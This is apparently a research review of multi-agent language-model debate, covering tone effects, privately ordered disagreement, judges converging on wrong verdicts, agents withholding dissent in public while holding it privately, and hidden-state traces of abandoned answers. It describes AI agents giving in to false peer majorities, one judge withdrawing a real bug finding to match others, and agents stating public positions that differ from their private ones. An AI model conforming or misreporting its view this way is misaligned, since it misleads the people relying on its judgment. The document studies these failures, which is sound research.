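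Gemini's ratings seem reliable enough for comparing tones. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same instructions, matched them on 44 of 50 replies, and a human author who reviewed the same replies agreed with 43 of the ratings. The two models agreed in 48 of 50 cases on whether an agent's main conclusion had changed.

### What tone changed

Agents expressed strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of their replies under friendly instructions, depending on the setting, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. They rarely changed their answers, however, switching options in just 4.1% to 5.2% of turns in the two-member debates.

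An earlier version of Qian's paper, which used different models, shows more clearly what replaces strong agreement. Its groups consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each debate had a single tone throughout. In three-round debates, the agents labelled their replies as follows.

| Tone | Fully agreed | Partially agreed | Partially disagreed | Fully disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
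| Friendly | 74.8% | 23.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Neutral | 57.2% | 40.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Hostile | 24.4% | 67.1% | 8.5% | 0% |

Hostile agents mostly agreed with reservations. A friendly prompt also distorts the results, raising full agreement by about 18 points compared with the neutral prompt. Treating a friendly group's near-unanimous agreement as evidence that a question is settled is the same kind of mistake as treating a hostile group's objections as evidence of controversy.

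The agents' own labels may understate how much they disagreed. In one-round debates, agents labelled 7.3% of their hostile replies as partial disagreement, while an earlier Gemini model that rated the text of the replies put the figure at 28.3%. Across all tones, the labels and ratings matched in 78.5% of cases, and where they differed, Gemini's rating usually indicated more disagreement than the agent's label. A system that counts only agents' own labels could therefore miss a lot of disagreement.

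In the earlier version, Qian also tested whether the hostile agents' disagreement depended on their instruction to be hostile. The test used 39 first-round replies, on 19 questions, in which a hostile agent had disagreed. For each reply, the same model answered the same message twice more, once with the instruction and once without it. The repeat with the instruction was needed for comparison because models often change their answers when simply asked again, as Hao and colleagues found.

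Removing the instruction made a return to agreement 11.8 percentage points more common, averaged across the questions. Taken at face value, this means roughly one in eight of these disagreements existed only because of the instruction. The evidence is suggestive at best, because removal increased agreement on five questions and made no difference on the other 14. If the instruction had no effect, all five would still change in the same direction about 6% of the time.

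### The order to oppose

In the forced-disagreement test, Qian compared 300 cases in which an agent replied naturally with 300 in which it also received a private order to disagree. The agent had to take "the opposing side to the central conclusion" of the message it had just received and defend that side with concrete reasons. It could not invent facts, mention the order or merely criticise the wording, but it could choose whatever agreement label best described its reply. The order applied to one reply, and the agent kept the friendly, neutral or hostile tone assigned to that turn.

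The recipient, the agent whose message the challenger had opposed, then replied without knowing about the order.

| | Natural reply | Forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger strongly agreed | 52.3% | 0% |
| Recipient answered with "leaning disagree" | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Recipient changed its option | 6.4% | 7.7% |

All 300 forced replies disagreed, which is perfect role fidelity, whereas Dietrich's advocates usually left their roles when a fact-check went against them. Qian's challengers had an easier job, because they had to hold the assigned side for only one message, no fact-checker could contradict them, and their instructions were more explicit. Still, the result fits the idea that agents can argue an assigned side more consistently on questions of opinion.

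In 157 of the 300 cases, the same agent would have strongly agreed if it had not been ordered to disagree. Its disagreement in those cases was false in the sense that it did not reflect the agent's own position. The true number of false disagreements could be higher, because some of the other replies given without the order may have agreed with reservations.

A recipient that still holds its original view can hardly agree with a message that rejects it. Under Qian's definitions, "leaning disagree" means opposing the message's main point on balance while accepting meaningful parts of its case. A recipient can reasonably answer a competent opponent this way without becoming more argumentative in general. Its disagreement is usually sincere, since its own answer supports it, but much of it would not have appeared if the challenger had not been ordered to disagree.

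One private instruction can therefore produce two opposing messages in a transcript. A reader might conclude that the agents disagree on the question, although in most of these cases the challenger would have endorsed the other agent's position without the instruction. This could mislead a system like TRUST, which treats disagreement among its advocates as a reason for another review.

Recipients rarely changed their chosen option. The rates of change, 7.7% and 6.4%, differ by about four recipients out of 300, while about 150 more recipients answered with leaning disagreement. If the cases were independent, a 95% interval for the difference in rates would run from about −3 to +5 points. The test therefore rules out a large effect on the chosen option, but not a small one. The interval would probably be wider because several cases can come from the same question.

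Nemeth's explanation for why people resist a devil's advocate can't account for the recipients' steadiness, because nobody told them the challenger was acting. Qian's test is also not a close AI equivalent of Nemeth's comparison, because most of the natural replies were not dissent. A closer equivalent would use only the cases in which the challenger naturally disagreed and compare its sincere objections with ordered ones.

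### Movement without a new answer

Forced disagreement can weaken a model's endorsement of a position even when the model keeps the same option. For one open-weight model, mean endorsement of its earlier position fell from 6.76 (between "mostly agree" and "completely agree") to 5.54 (between "somewhat agree" and "mostly agree") on the seven-point scale.

This fall may not reflect a change of opinion. Qian asked about the earlier text as a whole, so a model that would revise one sentence can give a lower rating while holding the same opinion. Inkling's concession about university as a human right could lower a rating in this way. A score of 6.76 also has little room to rise, so if an opposing message only makes the model less certain which letter to choose, some of the probability will shift to lower-scoring letters and the average will fall.

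In an earlier version, Qian tried to separate persuasion from this kind of uncertainty. Qian wrote 36 policy statements, such as "Space exploration is a worthwhile use of public funds." One model gave its view and a second model argued the other side. Qian then compared the first model's rating after the argument with its rating after a procedural message of about the same length. The adjusted figures below exclude the part of the movement that a change in the spread of the probabilities alone could explain.

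| Model | Movement toward the opponent | Adjusted movement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.47 points | 1.19 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.75 points | 0.43 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 points | 0.06 points |

The adjusted movement was statistically clear for DeepSeek and Qwen, but not for Llama. Relevant arguments also moved DeepSeek and Qwen more than forceful arguments about an unrelated statement did, so these two models were responding at least partly to the content and not just to the presence of an opponent. The estimates rest on only 8 to 15 statements per model, and nobody independently checked the quality of the arguments. The ratings were also taken immediately after an argument, so the shifts may not last.

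Ordered opposition probably has some influence, based on these readings. It seems able to weaken a model's support for a position without often changing the option the model selects. A designer who wants agents to qualify their views might find this useful, but counting the disagreeing messages would greatly exaggerate the effect.

### Questions without a correct answer

Qian's questions have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the forced objections were any good. An agent that keeps its answer after an objection might be resisting a weak argument or ignoring a strong one. Detection and false-alarm rates can't be calculated, because nobody has established which positions are faulty. Asad and colleagues gave their devil a similarly unconditional order, but a classifier could at least label the answers in those debates as safe or unsafe.

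The choice of questions may also have kept the number of switches low. Some concern disputed policies, but others ask for an opinion of the Pakistani Taliban or whether people who speak a different language would make unwelcome neighbours. Current models probably give much the same answer to questions of the second kind every time. A challenger ordered to attack that answer may have few good arguments, and the recipient is probably right not to switch.

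On questions with correct answers, Wynn and colleagues' agents often gave up right answers, and debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. A single dissenter can also have considerable influence on factual questions. The small number of switches among Qian's agents therefore doesn't show that agents are generally hard to sway. Qian's agents ran on newer models and answered opinion questions, and either difference could explain why they kept their answers.

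The earlier version of Qian's paper tried to measure whether debate improved the final answer. After each debate, Claude Opus 4.8 combined the agents' views into one answer, and it did the same for agents that had never talked to one another. A jury of three models compared the two combined answers on how well they covered the issue, dealt with opposing views, committed to a position and reasoned. All 299 comparisons ended in a tie.

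A jury that always declares a tie might be unable to tell good answers from bad, so Qian also showed it answers damaged on purpose. The jury preferred the original in all 16 cases of severe damage, such as an answer replaced with one to a different question, but in none of the 12 cases of moderate damage, even though some of those answers were missing a consideration or their stated position. The 299 ties therefore rule out only very large improvements. They also come from debates in which agents were free to agree, so they don't measure the effect of forced opposition.

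Results on factual questions were inconclusive. On 50 questions that required combining several pieces of information, the group scored 94% without debate and 92% with it, a difference of one question. Accuracy was already so high without debate that there was little room for improvement.

### Giving agents different information

In the forced-disagreement test, all the agents had the same question, options and discussion, and none could look anything up. Their models had different training, but no agent had a document that the others lacked. A challenger in that position can rearrange arguments or emphasise a neglected one, but it can't report a fact that only it has seen.

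Qian therefore advises designers to give agents different information, but the paper does not test this. The advice is plausible because results depended heavily on what the agents had read in both Qi and colleagues' search for contradictions and Pitre and colleagues' comparison of groups with and without roles. Qian also cites an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, while results on other tasks were mixed. But the difference in information there was between the debaters and the judge, not among the agents as Qian advises.

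Disagreement can also be misleading when agents have different information. If one agent has read only the case for a policy and another only the case against it, they may disagree just because neither has seen everything. That disagreement is sincere, but sharing the documents might resolve it. If the agents still disagree after reading everything, the evidence may be open to more than one reading.

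A direct test could give some challengers only Qian's private order, some only a private document, some both and some neither, all on questions with correct answers. If Qian is right, the document should help recipients correct their mistakes even when nobody has told the challenger to object, while the order alone should mostly add argument. The test would also need questions that recipients have already answered correctly, to measure how often each kind of challenger persuades them to change their answers.

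## Disagreement that exists before any role is assigned

Qian's challengers usually argued against positions they would otherwise have endorsed. But agents that answer a question separately often disagree without being told to, and a designer can record their first answers before discussion begins. Recording them is useful only if the agents tend to disagree when the group is wrong and the disagreement reaches whoever needs it.

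### First answers as a warning of error

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models wrote 600 solutions to short programming problems, and seven other models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each program was correct. At first, no judge saw another's verdict. Shu then ran every program against a full set of tests to find out which verdicts were right.

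When the judges split four to three, the majority was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% on all other programs. A narrow vote was therefore a useful warning of error, but dissent by at least one judge was a much weaker one. Shu followed 291 of the programs through several rounds of discussion. The first majority was wrong on 24 of these, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of the 24. Shu emphasises that this is two-thirds of the errors, but the judges also split on 160 of the 267 programs that the majority got right. Flagging 60% of the programs at random would have caught almost as many errors.

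Disagreement was more informative in Hao and colleagues' experiment, in which five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,048. The figures below are calculated from the published counts and averages.

| First answers | Warning sign | Wrong majorities flagged | Correct majorities flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven judges, 291 programs | Any split | 16 of 24 (67%) | 160 of 267 (60%) | 9% |
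| Seven judges, all 600 programs | Four to three | 34 of 107 (32%) | 64 of 493 (13%) | 35% |
| Five copies of GPT-4o, 4,900 questions | Any split | about 52% | about 12% | about 58% |

The five copies had identical prompts and a setting that favours the most likely answer, so they probably disagreed mostly when the top answers were almost equally likely, as Du and colleagues' results suggest. A panel of different models can also split because one judge is weak or unusually strict, so the size of its split is more informative than whether any judge dissented.

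### What one round of discussion removes

In Shu's later rounds, each judge saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and judged the program again. The judges were initially unanimous on 39.5% of the 291 programs, then on 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

The panel ended with 22 unanimous wrong verdicts and no other wrong ones. In one case, a judge that had found a real bug withdrew the finding because "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." This would count as a failure under Yao and colleagues' collapse rate, but a user who saw only the final votes would see seven judges in agreement.

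Discussion also made a later check useless. Shu replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Replacing one vote out of seven can reverse the majority only if the vote is four to three. Before discussion, the check corrected the verdict on two programs and made no correct verdict wrong. After one round of discussion, it changed nothing because almost no narrow votes remained. Two corrections out of 291 is a small benefit, but running the check before discussion takes no more work than running it afterward.

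The 291 programs were easier than average, because Shu had to drop any program if a judge's reply contained no readable verdict. Of the 277 programs dropped in the first round of discussion, 31.1% had started with a four-to-three vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Most of the unreadable replies came from one judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but the experiment provides little evidence of how discussion affects verdicts on the most contested programs.

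### Changes that happen without peers

The judges might have persuaded one another, or they might have changed their verdicts just because Shu asked them again. To find out which, Shu repeated the second round with different information in the prompt. The counts below cover 280 programs that had readable replies in every version.

| What each judge saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
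|---|---|
| First round, for comparison | 121 of 280 (43.2%) |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 234 (83.6%) |
| Invented verdicts with standard reasons | 219 (78.2%) |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 251 (89.6%) |
| Their verdicts and reasoning | 263 (93.9%) |

Having the judges take a second look without any peers produced about four-fifths of the rise in agreement. Seeing the other judges' reasoning added only 4.3 percentage points to the effect of seeing their verdicts. But peers did influence the direction of the changes. When judges were shown invented verdicts, 89.5% of their changes went toward the invented majority.

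Rechecking may mostly correct mistakes made by only one or two judges, which the majority had already outvoted. This would explain how agreement could rise so much while the majority's accuracy stayed the same. So asking each agent to double-check its answer can erase the disagreement a designer wants to record, even if the agents never communicate.

Hao and colleagues separated the effect of reconsidering from the effect of seeing peers' responses for individual agents. On the questions that had divided the five copies of GPT-4o, agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered without seeing their peers' responses. Starting from the same first answers, they changed 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning.

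To isolate the peers' influence, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when asked again alone. After seeing its peers' answers, the agent adopted one of them in 960 of these cases (29.3%). It went from wrong to right in 349 cases, only slightly more than the 295 in which it went from right to wrong. In the other 316, it switched from one wrong answer to another.

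The benefit disappeared when the agents voted. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote on the first answers was right 76.22% of the time. The vote was right 77.35% of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after they read their peers' answers and reasoning, but the exchange with peers used 57% more text.

The 37% rate of indecision does not hold for all models. On the same kind of questions, the rate was about 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The wording of the request also matters. In a separate test, GPT-4o agents changed 8.8% of their answers when simply asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. Anyone measuring the effect of a challenger therefore needs a control that uses the same model and similar wording.

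### Dissent that agents keep private

Some disagreement never appears in the discussion because agents give one answer in public and another in private. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang et al., 2026) measured this with nine models in a task where five agents choose between two job candidates. The stronger candidate has more positive findings overall, but the shared briefing lists three for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. The remaining findings are in private notes, so most agents initially favor the weaker candidate.

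In each of three rounds, each agent publishes a recommendation and may share one note. A separate prompt asks each agent for a recommendation that nobody else will see. An agent withholds dissent if it publishes the majority's recommendation after privately giving a different one. It internalises the majority's recommendation if its new private recommendation also matches.

Mansuri and colleagues use a simple model to show when a small correct minority can win over a team that is almost entirely wrong. Let *c* be the probability that a dissenter withholds, *a* the probability that an agent that withholds also internalises the majority's answer, and *γ* the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents toward the right answer. In each round, the size of the correct minority is multiplied by

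1 + (1 − *c*)*γ* − *ca*.

The minority grows only if *c* is below a critical value, *c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55, so a team that withholds 40% of its dissent gains correct members at 16% a round, while one that withholds 70% loses them at 17% a round.

The agents withheld less when told that "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and more when told that the team valued agreement. The further a team's withholding exceeded its critical value, the less the team gained from discussion. This pattern also held on two of three other sets of questions. It doesn't prove that withholding caused the losses, partly because the measure of withholding includes rounds in which an agent may have honestly changed its mind after reading new evidence.

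To test the cause, Mansuri and colleagues controlled what agents running on four of the models published. Making every agent publish the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. The test's design largely guaranteed this result, because the team's final answer is its most common public answer, and agents that must repeat the majority can rarely overturn it. In a more informative test, the researchers published every agent's private answer. This helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and private.

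Agents can also withhold evidence while stating their opinions openly. Models that reason at length before answering withheld fewer opinions than GPT-4o-mini, but they tended to share notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive evidence with the team more often and gained more from discussion, even though it was the weaker model. An instruction to speak up would not fix this, but a program could by showing every note to every agent, unless the notes are confidential or too long.

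### Traces of an unstated premise

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looks for disagreement in the model's internal calculations rather than in a private answer, which an agent still writes on request. Its questions take two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família, a model has to identify Spain and then Madrid. The agent answers correctly, three scripted peers all say Rome, and the agent answers again. Nobody mentions Spain, so if the agent switches to Rome, a trace of "Spain" inside the model can't have been copied from the conversation.

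A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The final state determines a score for every possible next token. A method called the logit lens converts the hidden state at an earlier layer into scores as if it were the final one. Ni and Zou mainly used the Jacobian lens, which first adjusts for what the later layers usually do:

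scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*).

Here *h* is the hidden state, *J* describes how small changes in *h* affect the final state on average, "norm" rescales the result, and *W* turns the rescaled result into scores. The logit lens is the same calculation without *J*. Ni and Zou recorded how often the unstated place ranked among the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. A result near 0 means the unstated place ranked there about as often as the unrelated one, and the maximum is 1.

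They also repeated the test with the agent's first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)". The trace figures below cover only agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace, visible | Trace, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
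| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Qwen3.5-4B rarely gave in when its own answer stayed in the prompt, but nearly always did when the answer was hidden. Llama gave in less when its answer was hidden, so no single setting suits every model. Ni and Zou had not planned this comparison, but the effect on Qwen3.5-4B is too large to dismiss. Two debate programs with the same roles could produce very different amounts of agreement just because only one shows agents their earlier answers.

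The traces do not show that an agent still believes its first answer. They reveal an intermediate step, the place that leads to the answer, and a model can work out that place again just by reading the question. Agents that gave in without having answered before had traces of it too. On average, agents that gave in also had traces of the place that leads to their peers' answer, and the method can't show which of the two places an agent accepts.

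A missing trace is also inconclusive. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a wrong answer whatever they thought, the trace fell to between 0.00 and 0.04 in three of the models, even though the agents had just answered correctly. They evidently did not need to work out the answer again to obey.

Ni and Zou also tried strengthening the trace by adding the original place's direction to the hidden state of agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of attempts with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they added the direction of an unrelated place. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in Gemma and Llama. In debates among three copies of a model, choosing the answer with the strongest trace was less accurate after one round than counting the stated answers, for all four models. Recording each agent's first answer is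 easier than measuring the trace and requires no access to the model's internals.

### One dissenter on a factual question

A recorded disagreement can help other agents as well as the person reading it. *Not Just RLHF* tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently alone. Before answering, the model read messages from three other models. The table shows how often it switched to a wrong answer when all three argued for it, and when one of them supported the right answer instead.

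| Where the messages appeared | Three wrong | One correct, with reasons | One correct, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 75.75% | 5.25% | 13.25% |
| As the model's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 24.50% | 34.75% |
| As the output of a tool | 97.75% | 44.25% | 55.25% |

These percentages are based on the model's hidden state, not its written answers. The researchers counted the model as giving in when its hidden state at one layer was closer to the typical pattern for the wrong answer than to the pattern for the right one.

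Most of the benefit remained when the dissenter gave no reasons, and part of it may come from breaking unanimity. When three unnamed messages argued for a wrong answer, adding a statement that all three agreed raised the rate of giving in from 35.75% to 81.00%. Testing a dissenter that named a different wrong answer would help separate the effect of breaking unanimity from the effect of supporting the right answer.

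The dissenter's task was also easy because it supported an answer the model already knew. Hao and colleagues ran a harder test with GPT-4o. When none of an agent's four peers had the right answer, the agent was right 5.6% of the time. With one correct peer, this rose only to 14.0%, but with two it rose to 61.2%. A lone dissenter seems to help a model keep a right answer much more than it helps the model find one.

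It is less clear whether an objection without reasons can also make a model abandon a correct answer, because the main experiments in *Not Just RLHF* do not test a wrong objection of this kind against a correct majority. The closest test set one wrong message with reasons against three correct ones. The model gave in to the wrong message less than 13% of the time when the messages came from the user and less than 7% when they appeared as its own replies. Without reasons, a wrong objection would probably sway the model no more often against the same majority.

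The risk is greater when no other agent supports the right answer. With no other messages present, a single unsupported sentence giving the wrong answer changed the model's answer on 64% of questions. That sentence was a plain statement in the user's message, so the figure may not apply to an agent that identifies itself as a critic. But a common design pairs one agent that answers with one critic that objects, leaving no other agent to defend a correct answer. It would be easy to measure how often an unsupported objection overturns correct work in that design.

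### A different model for each perspective

If the agents rarely disagree, a designer can look for agents that differ more. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had seven agents each rank three policy options according to an assigned value, such as security, pragmatism or simplicity. The agents first read a debate in which three advocates each defended one option, but they never saw one another's rankings. In one version, every role ran on Mistral-7B, while in the other, each of the seven agents ran on a different small model.

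Sela ran the single-model version 25 times and the mixed version 35 times on each of two questions. The main measure was how concentrated the agents' first choices were, from 0% for an even split to 100% for unanimity. The average votes below are calculated from that measure.

| Question | Models | Concentration | Average vote for the leading option | Winning option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | One | 70.9% | 5.6 of 7 | Intensive family support, 25 of 25 runs |
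| Child welfare | Seven | 46.1% | 4.5 of 7 | Intensive family support, 32 of 35 |
| Housing costs | One | 46.0% | 4.5 of 7 | Public housing, 23 of 25 |
| Housing costs | Seven | 22.9% | 3.4 of 7 | Rent control 15, public housing 12, deregulation 3, ties 5 |

Mixing the models moved roughly one vote in seven away from the leading option. On housing, this was enough to change which option usually won. On child welfare, the leading option still won nearly every time. It was the only one that offered families much more support, and most of the models favoured it. Mixing models revealed more disagreement mainly where the models already differed.

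Some of the extra disagreement came from agents failing to play their assigned roles, as in Dietrich's experiments. Three of the seven agents had the same value, security, but still behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how well each agent's reasoning followed its value, on a scale from 0 to 1. On child welfare, the security agent running on Gemma averaged about 0.97, while the one running on a Qwen coding model averaged about 0.59 and often argued from efficiency instead. Sela estimates that both agents reasoned faithfully from their values in only about half of the expected conflicts between values.

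The baseline is also narrow because it uses only Mistral-7B, and another single model might have produced more varied rankings. A stronger test would try each of the seven models in every part, then shuffle which model received which value. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the values and how much from the models.

Keeping the rankings separate was probably important too. In an earlier design, Sela showed the agents one another's criticisms and asked them to reconsider. They tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticised, even if none of them had originally chosen it. Their agreement reflected the lack of criticism of that option more than any agent's own view.

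### Errors that every agent shares

Recording disagreement can't reveal an error that every agent makes. In Shu's experiment, all seven judges initially gave the same wrong verdict on eight of the 291 programs, although each judge came from a different company. Copies of one model are probably more likely to share an error. Hao and colleagues' published averages imply that all five copies of GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer to roughly 550 of the 4,900 questions, which would be nearly half of the questions the majority got wrong.

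Discussion is unlikely to help in these cases, because no agent has the right answer. Even when the five copies disagreed, often none of them had the right answer. Among agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when asked again alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right one.

This is the strongest reason to assign a critic, which can examine an answer that nobody disputes. But unanimous answers are also more likely to be right, so a critic will raise more false alarms for each error it finds than it would on disputed answers. Shu's judges were unanimous on 115 of the 291 programs. A critic that flagged 80% of wrong verdicts and 20% of correct ones would find about six of the eight errors and raise about 21 false alarms. This estimate assumes the critic does not make the same mistake as the seven judges. It would be more likely to avoid that mistake if it had information they lacked,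 such as the results of running the program.
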